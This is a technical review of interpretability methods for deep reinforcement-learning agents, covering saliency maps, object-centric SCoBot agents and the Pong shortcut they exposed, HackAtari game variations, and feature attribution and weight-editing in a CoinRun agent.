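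*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps of ordinary PPO agents in six games, made by blurring parts of the screen, with the output of a network trained on Atari-HEAD to predict where an expert would look. The average correlation was 0.17 before the agents were trained and 0.32 afterwards, and it rose along with their scores. This is reasonable evidence that training leads agents to attend to many of the objects that people watch.

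Agreement with human gaze isn't evidence that an agent's maps are faithful. Guo and colleagues' gaze predictor had a correlation of 0.56 with human gaze, so by that test its maps would be better than the agents' own, even though it produces them without any information about the agent. An untrained network's maps also match human gaze to some extent, probably because bright, distinct objects attract people's eyes and also produce large effects when blurred. And if an agent relies on something that people ignore, such as a timer, a faithful map has to differ from human gaze.

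People also use information they aren't looking at. Guo and colleagues found that Breakout agents with a discount factor of 0.9999 responded strongly to the display of remaining lives. Human players rarely look at such displays, but they can remember how many lives they have left.

Human-like attention also doesn't guarantee a good move. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, agents' maps were more like human gaze just before they lost a life than at other times. In one frame, the agent's map and the human one both highlighted Pac-Man and a nearby ghost, and the agent ran into the ghost. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became less human-like before the agent lost a life, and in one example the agent's map didn't highlight an enemy at all. Guo and colleagues suggest using this contrast to separate failures of perception from failures of decision-making, but note that such hypotheses need testing by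 changing the game.

### Sparse attention on Procgen

A network that learns to mask distractions on its training levels may mask the wrong things on new ones. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by masking connections inside the network instead of pixels. Their agent divides the screen's features by position, and the positions exchange information through several attention layers. The agent learns which connections to mask based only on the features at each connection's two ends, so it doesn't need to recognize the whole screen to decide what to ignore.

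A chain of open connections from a position to the output is a path. Training adds a penalty,

(α − open paths / possible paths)²,

which pushes the share of open paths towards a target α, normally 5%. The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games and tested them on 100 new levels. These are six of the average returns on the new levels:

| Game | Convolutional network | Attention | Attention with masked image | Sparse attention |
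|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 |
| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
| StarPilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 |
| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |
| CoinRun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 |

Sparse attention outperformed ordinary attention in average return in all ten games, and outperformed the convolutional network in every game but CoinRun. The gains were small in Maze, where the agent has to take in most of the screen. Some of the improvement comes from learning the training levels better. In Dodgeball, the return on those levels rose from 5.33 with ordinary attention to 13.24 with sparse attention.

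In sample frames from Dodgeball, the ordinary attention agent highlighted distant enemies and walls, while the sparse agent highlighted its immediate surroundings on both a training level and a new one. Horsch and colleagues consider the sparse agent's strategy more general, which fits the scores, but they didn't move the distant enemies to check whether the sparse agent ignores them. Closed connections have an advantage over small softmax weights because they pass on no information. But the features at each position come from convolutional layers, so an open connection from one position can carry information from the area around it.

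## Do agents built on named objects expose shortcuts that saliency maps miss?

Attention agents take pixels as input, so even an exact map of where they attend doesn't show what information they use from each place. An object-centric agent receives a list of objects and their properties, or an image with everything but the objects blacked out. If it chooses moves using a number like "vertical distance between the two paddles", a person can see what information it relies on. In Pong, this led researchers to a shortcut that nobody had noticed in the saliency maps.

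### Copying the opponent in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) presents saliency maps of DQN and PPO agents that played Pong well. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. A good player would also watch the ball, track their own paddle and aim away from the opponent. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the agents did no better than random play.

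The shortcut works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 0.996. An agent can therefore put its own paddle in roughly the right place by copying the opponent's. The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

Hiding the opponent produces screens that never appeared in training, so this test alone is weak evidence. A second variation, "lazy enemy", mostly avoids this problem. The opponent stands still after hitting the ball and moves again only once the agent has returned it. Every object looks the same, but the opponent's vertical position no longer shows where the ball is. An agent that follows the ball should do at least as well as usual. In tests from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close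 to Human Intelligence*, a DQN agent's score dropped from 19 to −15 and a PPO agent's from 18 to −15, where −21 means losing every point.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on both the faithfulness and the "granularity" of saliency maps. Their case is much stronger for granularity. The maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, which did affect the agents, but couldn't show that the agents used it as a stand-in for the ball rather than as something to aim past. A map that scores whole objects, like Iyer and colleagues', would have the same limitation because it scores each object separately. The highlight on the ball may also be accurate, since an agent could copy the opponent's height and still use the ball for something else, such as timing.

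The agents in the newer study appeared to watch everything a person would watch, but the flaw was in how they used what they saw. Greydanus and colleagues suspected a different flaw in their Pong agent, which seemed to ignore the ball while it lined up its kill shot.

### How a SCoBot chooses a move

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut by reading the rules of a different agent, which they call a successive concept bottleneck agent, or SCoBot. "Bottleneck" means that everything the agent knows about the screen has to pass through a set of named quantities. They build one as follows:

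1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list. Each object has a type (such as "ball"), its current and previous positions, its height and width, its main colour and, in some games, the direction it faces.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from the list. These include the distance between two objects along each axis, an object's speed, and the point where one object's path will pass another.
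3. A small network with two layers of 64 units receives the relations and outputs a move. The researchers train it with PPO for 20 million frames.
4. After training, an algorithm called VIPER produces a decision tree that imitates the network. The tree then replaces the network as the agent's policy.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one number with a threshold. One published example comes from Skiing, where the player steers downhill between pairs of flags. Suppose the skier is at horizontal position 40 and the left flag is at 60 (the positions are invented, but the rule is real). The second stage computes the signed distance, 60 − 40 = 20. This is greater than the tree's threshold of 15, so the agent steers right. If the skier were at 50, the distance would be 10, the test would fail, and the tree would go on to a different branch.

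The second stage matters because a tree of this kind can't subtract one input from another. Given only the two positions, it would have to approximate "the flag is more than 15 pixels to the right" with a series of separate tests, such as whether the skier is left of 40 and the flag right of 55, then whether the skier is left of 50 and the flag right of 65. A network can compute the difference from the positions. When the researchers removed the relations, the decision trees got worse in six of nine games, while the networks got noticeably worse only in Seaquest.

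In Pong, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This was odd because the game requires hitting a ball, so the researchers examined the opponent's movement and found that it tracks the ball.

The tree is the policy, so it is necessarily faithful to the agent that uses it. But it may not be faithful to the network it imitates, and it describes a DQN agent even less directly. For the pixel agents, the tree supplied a hypothesis, which was then tested on the altered versions of Pong.

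### Scores in nine games

The next table gives average scores over three training runs. "Guided" SCoBots had help from the researchers, who removed objects and relations they considered unimportant and sometimes added extra rewards:

| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | PPO from pixels | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 23 | 161 |
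| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Guided SCoBots beat the pixel agent in seven of the nine games, although the extra rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing make those two comparisons unfair. The pixel agent is also a weak baseline in some games. On an older version of the Atari software, without sticky actions, the group's own pixel agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, far above any SCoBot in the table. They trained that agent with capped rewards as well, and they give no SCoBot scores for the older version. The safest conclusion is that a policy made of readable tests can play these games reasonably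 well.

### Repairing Pong, Kangaroo and Skiing

Once people can name the information an agent relies on, they can remove it. Delfosse and colleagues describe a repair for Pong that would remove only the distance between the two paddles, but they tested a broader one, in which they deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play with the opponent hidden. It won points with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

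The second result was guaranteed, because hiding the opponent can't affect an agent that never receives the opponent's position. The experiment does show that an agent can play Pong well without this information, although it can't choose its shots by where the opponent is, as a strong human player would. The researchers also left the opponent in and rewarded the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and they report that those agents didn't rely on the opponent either.

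In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so ordinary agents learn to do that. The researchers changed the reward, which was easy to do in terms of objects. The agent earned a bonus for moving left or right, whichever led towards the joey on that floor, and a smaller bonus for moving up. The guided SCoBot then completed the level every time in the test. The pixel agents and unguided SCoBots never completed it, even when their scores were respectable.

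Kangaroo is weaker evidence than Pong for the value of named objects, because anyone watching the agent could see, without a saliency map, that it stayed downstairs to fight. The fault was in how the game awards points.

An extra reward can go wrong, as it did in Skiing. The game counts the gates the skier passes but gives the reward only at the end, so agents struggle to connect it with their actions. The researchers first rewarded the agent for being close to both flags, and it learned to stop between them and stay there. They then added a reward for downhill speed, and the average score rose to −6,530, about 83% of the way from random play to the human score.

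### What the object lists cost

The SCoBots in these experiments got their object lists from *OCAtari* (2023), software that reads objects from the console's memory with almost no mistakes. A SCoBot therefore starts with the coordinates of objects, such as a ball, that a pixel agent has to learn to recognize.

People also chose the relations, and for guided agents they did so game by game. In Kangaroo, for example, they kept only the two objects nearest the player. These choices limit the explanation as well as the agent, since a tree can't include anything that isn't on its list. Nothing on the list describes the maze in Ms. Pac-Man well, and Delfosse and colleagues leave mazes to future work.

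One test simulated a worse extractor by dropping 5% of the objects at random and shifting the rest by about 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained on these noisy lists did about as well as those trained without the noise in every game but Kangaroo. However, the test used the networks from the third stage, and a tree with sharp thresholds might cope less well with 3-pixel shifts in an object's position.

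Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced OCAtari with a learned extractor. It has a network that learns to redraw each frame from separate codes for the objects and the background, with extra training terms that use the objects' motion. A clustering step sorts the objects into types, and a tracker matches them from one frame to the next. Instead of a tree, the final policy is a set of if-then rules that vote on the move. These are the scores for the settings that worked best with learned objects and rules:

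| Objects | Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OCAtari | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| From OCAtari | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |

The full system worked in Pong but lost almost half of its score in Boxing, mostly because of the extractor. The Pong result also depended on the settings, since the learned objects and rules scored between −8 and −3 with three other combinations of network size and relations. In Skiing, the extractor labelled many trees as the player. The researchers didn't train an agent on that game because its delayed reward requires extra techniques.

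The rules were also hard to read, even though they were written in named quantities. Grandien and colleagues concede that there are too many, that their conditions are long, and that several rules with different answers can apply to the same screen. This matters because finding the Pong shortcut depended on someone reading a rule and thinking it strange.

### Making the games easier

The Pong result left open how many other agents depend on a similar shortcut. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* introduces HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games for testing this. Unlike Toybox, HackAtari keeps the original games and overwrites bytes in the console's memory while they run. For the lazy enemy, the program checks the byte that holds the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, resets the opponent's vertical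 position to its previous value.

The collection has more than 224 variations of at least 33 games. The main experiment used 32 of them, in 17 games. (One passage gives 30, but the full list has 32.)

Most of the variations are meant to make a game easier, or at least no harder, because an agent's failure at a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty. An agent that fails at Freeway when the cars stop moving must have been relying on something other than an ability to cross the road in the ordinary sense.

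To check that the changes simplify the games, the researchers ran an online study with 15 games and one variation of each. They analysed data from 128 of the 160 people who finished, excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15.

The researchers measured the change in score after subtracting what random play earns:

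change = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

M and R are the score and the random score in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variation. In Freeway, people's average score rose from 17.7 to 35.8 when the cars stopped, and the random score rose from 0 to 0.5, so the change is (35.3 − 17.7) / 17.7, or +99%. The PPO agent's score fell from 31 to 7.6, a change of −77%.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in BankHeist and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Some of the results:

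| Variation | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong, lazy enemy | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
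| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The comparison favors the human players. They always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and nobody played the original game twice as a control. They could also keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights were fixed, and the sample instruction page described what had changed. These advantages matter little in Freeway, where the scores doubled, but practice alone could explain the small gains in Pong and Space Invaders.

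People were much worse than the agents at most of the original games, so a better percentage doesn't mean a better score. In lazy-enemy Pong, IMPALA still scored 6, far above the human score of −12.

### What a drop in score can show

The researchers take the drops as proof that the agents rely on shortcuts. This is convincing for lazy-enemy Pong, because the variation breaks exactly one specific shortcut. Other drops are harder to interpret.

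An agent that scores in Kangaroo by punching monkeys cannot score once the monkeys are removed. Its zero confirms that it wasn't going to rescue the joey, but the rewards made this predictable, and the result is little evidence of what the agent recognizes on the screen. Removing the enemies from Seaquest has the same effect on an agent that scores by shooting them. Turning the player red in Boxing doesn't change the rules, but it gives the network an image unlike any in training. The agent may have identified itself by colour, or the unfamiliar image may just have made its activations erratic.

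IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience on many machines at once, did best among the pixel agents. Its average on the variations stayed above the level of professional game testers, even though it lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games from the human study. The average stayed high because its original scores in some games were so high. In Space Invaders, for example, it lost more than a quarter of its points when the shields moved but still scored about five times the testers' 1,669.

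It is unclear why IMPALA holds up better. The researchers credit its larger network in one passage and its training algorithm in another, and no experiment separates the two. Their main text says that all the other agents used DQN's convolutional design, but the appendix lists an IMPALA-style network for PPO. If the appendix is right, the network can't be the whole explanation, because PPO did far worse.

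SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes barely affected SCoBots or the other object-centric agents, as expected for agents that receive a list of positions. But most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in every kind of object-centric agent, so giving an agent the right objects doesn't ensure that it learns the right rule about them.

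### Masks instead of lists

A list of named objects may not be the best tool if the aim is only to stop agents from using shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called OCCAM, which keeps the image and the convolutional network but blacks out everything outside the boxes around objects. It compares four versions. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks replace every object with a white box, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and "planes" put each type in a separate image.

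They trained PPO agents on each kind of input, as well as on ordinary pixels and on a plain list of object properties, and tested them in altered Pong:

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | not given |
| Object masks | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of objects | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

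The agent given the symbolic list did worst, losing every point to the lazy enemy. The masked agents could see the opponent throughout training and still mostly learned to follow the ball. Blüml and colleagues conclude that fixing the shortcut in Pong doesn't require a symbolic list.

They suggest that the convolutional network helps because it looks at small areas of the image, and only the ball touches the paddle. In a list, the opponent's height is one number among others, and copying it is as easy as copying the ball's. This would explain why the list did so badly, but not why the masks beat ordinary pixels, since both used a convolutional network and Pong's background is already nearly plain. Perhaps the masks made the small ball stand out more, but none of the tests checks this.

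The scores depend on the test settings. Blüml and colleagues switched off sticky actions, and a C51 agent, a relative of DQN, still scored 18 against the lazy enemy. In the HackAtari tests, with sticky actions on, a C51 agent from the same public collection scored −13. The masks kept a smaller advantage when the settings changed, with the object-mask score dropping from 18 to 12.

Masks protected agents well against colour changes. When Blüml and colleagues recoloured both boxers in Boxing, the pixel agent's score fell from 96 to −2, the object-mask agent's from 97 to 77, and the binary-mask agent's only from 99 to 96. Object masks did worse than binary masks because they still show the colours.

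In River Raid, masking created a shortcut. The player flies a jet along a winding river, and the masks black out the banks. Unable to see the banks, the masked agents apparently memorized the course. They scored about 8,000, the same as the pixel agent, but when the researchers made the river straight, the masked agents lost about two thirds of their score, while the pixel agent lost 15%.

Neither lists nor masks keep an agent from learning shortcuts, and each can encourage new ones. Lists do make shortcuts easier to find. The Pong SCoBot and the pixel agents failed in the same way, but only the SCoBot had a rule that someone could read, question and remove. A masked agent that plays better is still as hard to read as any other convolutional network, and its saliency map would raise the same doubts. Even with the tree, the rule about the two paddles looked like a shortcut only to someone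 who knew or found out how the opponent moves.

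## How were object features found and tested inside a CoinRun agent?

An object-centric agent is given objects that people have already named, but a network that receives only pixels may learn to detect coins and enemies by itself. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for such detectors inside a CoinRun agent. They traced the agent's value estimate back to a hidden layer, grouped that layer's activity into a handful of features, and labelled each feature with the object it seemed to detect. They then tested two of the labels by editing the network's weights to delete the corresponding feature, and counted the agent's deaths by cause.

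### The network

Hilton and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its network has no memory and receives one 64 by 64 colour image at a time, so researchers don't have to interpret several frames together. A single image still includes the character's speed, because the original CoinRun paints two small squares in the top left corner whose shades show the horizontal and vertical speed.

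The image passes through five convolutional layers and then through fully connected layers of 256, 512 and 10 units. The ten outputs are nine logits, one per action, and a value estimate, which is roughly the agent's estimated chance of reaching the coin.

The researchers adapted this design from IMPALA's network to make it easier to interpret. The change that seemed to matter most was using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12. The 12-layer version spread its object detectors over several layers and mixed them with features that were hard to interpret, while the 5-layer version concentrated them in the third layer, where each unit responds to a 24-by-24-pixel patch. Earlier layers seemed to respond to memorized arrangements of colours, and later ones to combinations of objects that the researchers couldn't decipher.

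They therefore studied the third layer, which was a sensible choice. But the results come from a network built to be readable, at its most readable layer, after training on a very large number of levels, so other agents may be harder to interpret.

### Dividing the value estimate among activations

Let a = A(x) be the third layer's activations for screen x, and let F be everything the network does afterwards to compute the value. Then V(x) = F(A(x)). A simple way to attribute the value to activation i is to multiply the activation by its gradient:

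aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ.

Like the pixel gradients described earlier, this attribution method fails where the output levels off. For example, if F(a) = min(a, 1) and the activation is a = 2, the gradient is 0, so the attribution is 2 × 0 = 0, even though the activation raised the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients solve this problem. The method comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who use the same function as an example. It scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values and averages the slope along the way:

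attributionᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα.

In the example, the scaled activation is 2α. The slope is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so its average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

The attributions always add up to the change in the output. To see why, define g(α) = F(αa), the output when every activation is scaled by α. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa).

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0). Therefore

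Σᵢ attributionᵢ = F(a) − F(0) = V(x) − F(0).

F(0) is the value the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole output. In the CoinRun agent, F(0) was about as large as the average value estimate, so the attributions instead explain why a screen's value is above or below average. If F(0) is 0.90 and the value is 0.94, the attributions add up to 0.04, which might consist of 0.07 for a coin and −0.03 for a buzzsaw. Hilton and colleagues call positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news".

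A computer has to approximate the integral by measuring the slope at a limited number of points. Hilton and colleagues used ten (α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1), while Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to come within 5%. With ten points, the attribution in the example is 0.8 instead of 1 if the software treats the slope at the corner as zero. Comparing the sum of the attributions with V(x) − F(0) reveals such errors, but neither this check nor the conservation rule in relevance propagation can show whether the method divided the total sensibly.

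### From channels to objects

The third layer has 32 channels, each covering a grid of roughly 32 by 32 positions, so every frame produces about 33,000 attributions. Adding up the channels at each position gives a saliency map, which shows where something mattered but not what the network detected there. Adding up the positions in each channel shows what the network detected but loses the locations.

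In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used matrix factorization to find groups of activations that tend to occur together in an image classifier. They note that the best groups depend on the question, since factorizing the activations shows what the network detected and factorizing the attributions shows what caused its output. Their groups were specific to a single image. Hilton and colleagues wanted groups that would apply to the whole game, so they factorized the attributions from a few thousand frames at once.

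They arranged the attributions in a matrix M, with a row for every position in every frame and a column for every channel. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates M as a product of two much smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and W gives the amount of each direction at each position. Because no entry in either matrix can be negative, directions can't cancel each other, which tends to make the groups easier to interpret.

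Attributions can be negative, however. The researchers got around this by putting the positive and negative parts in separate rows and dropping the minus signs. For example, take three positions and three channels:

| Object at the position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby buzzsaw | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Distant buzzsaw | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

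The positive part contains only the coin's 0.05. The negative part, with its signs removed, contains (0.04, 0.02, 0) and (0.02, 0.01, 0). Two directions are enough to reproduce these values. The vectors in the negative part are 0.02 and 0.01 times (2, 1, 0), and the coin's value is 0.05 times (0, 0, 1). Since both parts share the same set of directions, a feature can contribute positively in one place and negatively in another.

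In the CoinRun agent, each direction was close to a single channel, so the factorization mostly picked out the channels that mattered most to the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues asked for four directions and labelled the resulting features "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". Their interface draws these over each frame of a game in different colours. Attribution was very concentrated. In one frame, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution.

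### How the features got their labels

The researchers labelled features using real game frames, because images generated to activate the channels showed only clouds of colour. For each direction, they found the frames and positions where it was most active and cut out those patches. If nearly all the patches showed a coin, they called the direction a coin feature.

Some features had no single meaning. When the researchers factorized activations instead of attributions, they labelled one of the 16 features "velocity info or left edge of screen" and ended another label with a question mark. This is partly because the agent is always in the centre of the CoinRun screen and the speed squares are always in the top left. A channel can therefore respond to speed in the corner and to an unrelated object elsewhere, and their positions keep the two distinct. To expose this, the researchers also searched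 for the strongest example at each position separately. They found that the coin feature also responded to the speed square when the agent was running right at full speed.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can also be misleading. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1.0 for a platform and 0.2 more if there is a buzzsaw on it. Its strongest examples will all show buzzsaws, although the feature mostly responds to platforms. Something similar happened with a feature that the researchers had labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), Hilton pointed out that all of its examples contained buzzsaws but that it was often active on platforms without any. Showing examples of medium and weak activity would help catch such mistakes.

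### Failed levels

The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues stepped through a few of these failures with their interface and could usually work out what had happened. They describe three:

- A moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for it to avoid a collision.
- The agent pressed "down", which cancels a jump if it comes right after "up". But "down" also makes the character step off a box, and it stepped onto an enemy.
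- The platform where the agent was about to land moved below the bottom of the screen, and the agent didn't travel far enough to reach it.

The hidden buzzsaw and the vanished platform caused problems because the agent has no memory and can react only to what is on the screen. Unlucky random choices of move often contributed too.

These explanations are plausible and rely on known facts about the network as well as attributions. But the researchers selected the examples and didn't replay them with changes. Replaying the first failure with the buzzsaw kept visible, for example, would have shown whether the agent would have survived.

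### "Hallucinations"

The researchers also looked for moments when the value estimate itself was wrong. They searched with generalized advantage estimation, a measure from PPO training of how much better or worse things turned out than the critic expected. At each step, the surprise is

δ = reward + γ × (value of the next state) − (value of this state),

and the measure adds up the surprises from that step onwards, with each one counting about 5% less than the one before. If the value jumps from 0.95 to 0.98 for one frame and then drops back, there is a surprise of about +0.03 followed by one of about −0.03. Nothing in the game has to change for this to happen, so large surprises can point to errors in the critic.

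They found two cases, which they call hallucinations, in which the network appeared to detect an object that wasn't there. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for one step. The coin feature had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step. The agent's character, coloured grey-blue and crouching in front of a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but most of the effect came from the character.

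A saliency map could have highlighted the yellow-brown shape, but it would not have shown that the network was treating the shape like a coin. The feature's label adds that. If the label is right, repainting the shape in another colour should remove the jump, but the researchers don't report trying this.

In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most of the features had large positive and negative attributions at the same time, and much of the total attribution lay outside all of the directions that the factorization had found. This complicates the explanation of the false buzzsaw, and Hilton and colleagues say they have no good account of why it happens. One possible reason is that the factorization gives every frame equal weight, so a few unusual frames hardly influence which directions it finds.

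Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's actions. But the policy depends on the same third layer, so a longer false detection could have made the agent dodge a buzzsaw that didn't exist.

### Attributions with the wrong sign

Coins usually had positive attributions and hazards negative ones, but there were exceptions in ordinary frames too. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it.

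The researchers' best guess is that this comes from *collinearity*, which means that several cues tend to appear together, so training can't determine how much each should count. They give the example of coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. These two networks would be equally accurate in training:

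| | Coin | Long wall | Both together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Network B | +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

An attribution map of network B would show a negative attribution for the wall. This would accurately reflect what the network computes, but it would not mean that walls are dangerous or that the agent avoids them. The signs are informative about behaviour only when the two cues appear separately, which never happens in ordinary CoinRun levels.

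Collinearity is a reasonable explanation for the buzzsaw feature, since neighbouring patches of the screen are strongly correlated, but it remains a guess. Testing it would require screens where the correlated cues appear separately.

### Deleting a feature from the weights

The evidence so far depends on people looking at frames and finding the explanations sensible. To test the features quantitatively, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that it could no longer use one of them, then had the edited agent play.

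Let v be the feature's direction, a list of 32 numbers. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. In the three-channel example above, the buzzsaw direction is v = (2, 1, 0). If the activations at some position are (4, 2, 5), the part along v is 2 × (2, 1, 0) = (4, 2, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 0, 5), so the buzzsaw signal is gone and the coin signal is intact.

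The researchers built this step into the weights permanently. The next convolutional layer uses a filter of 5 by 5 cells, and at each cell a 32 by 32 matrix K turns incoming channels into outgoing ones. They replaced every K with PK. Since each direction was nearly a single channel, this set that channel's 800 outgoing weights (5 × 5 × 32) close to zero. They changed nothing else in the network and did not train the agent further.

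They made one agent blind to buzzsaws in this way and another blind to enemies moving left. As a comparison, they also ran the original agent on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. Each test covered 10,000 levels, and the table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
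| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature deleted | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature deleted | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Deleting the buzzsaw feature raised the number of deaths by buzzsaw from 37 to 1,276, as the feature's label predicted. All other failures together fell from 36 to 29, a difference small enough to be chance.

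The enemy edit was less precise. Deaths from left-moving enemies rose from 16 to 469, but deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 to 97. The researchers point out that enemies can turn around. An agent that fails to notice an enemy coming from the right may hit it just after it turns, and the death would then count as one from a right-moving enemy. That probably explains some of the increase, though the feature may also have helped the agent detect enemies moving right.

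### How much buzzsaw detection was left?

Even with invisible buzzsaws, the agent hit one in only 32.20% of levels, since some levels have none in the way and the agent jumps over others by luck. Complete blindness therefore corresponds to 32.20%, not 100%. The share of buzzsaw detection that the edit removed is

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 39%.

The other 61% can't be luck, because luck helps the agent just as much when the buzzsaws are invisible. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network also detects buzzsaws in ways that don't depend on the feature in their interface. They tried to find more of these by repeating the edit, but couldn't get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The remaining buzzsaw information may share channels with information about other objects. The platform feature that also responds to buzzsaws is one candidate,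 though nobody tested it.

The 39% figure measures deaths, which may not reflect how much information the edit removed. For example, an edit could remove most of a signal and still cause few deaths if what remains is enough to trigger a jump.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later reached a similar conclusion about another Procgen agent, a network with 15 convolutional layers that looks for cheese in a maze. They inspected 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 that track the cheese's location. They then tried to steer the agent to chosen squares by activating these channels at the matching positions. On a measure of how probable the moves to the target were at each step, activating one channel scored 0.647 on average and activating all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either,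 so the network probably has other ways of detecting cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

Both studies show that a clearly labelled feature can be real but only part of the mechanism. A monitor that relied on the buzzsaw feature to detect when the agent notices a buzzsaw could have missed many of the cases in which the agent dodged one.

### Why the edit is better evidence than a heatmap

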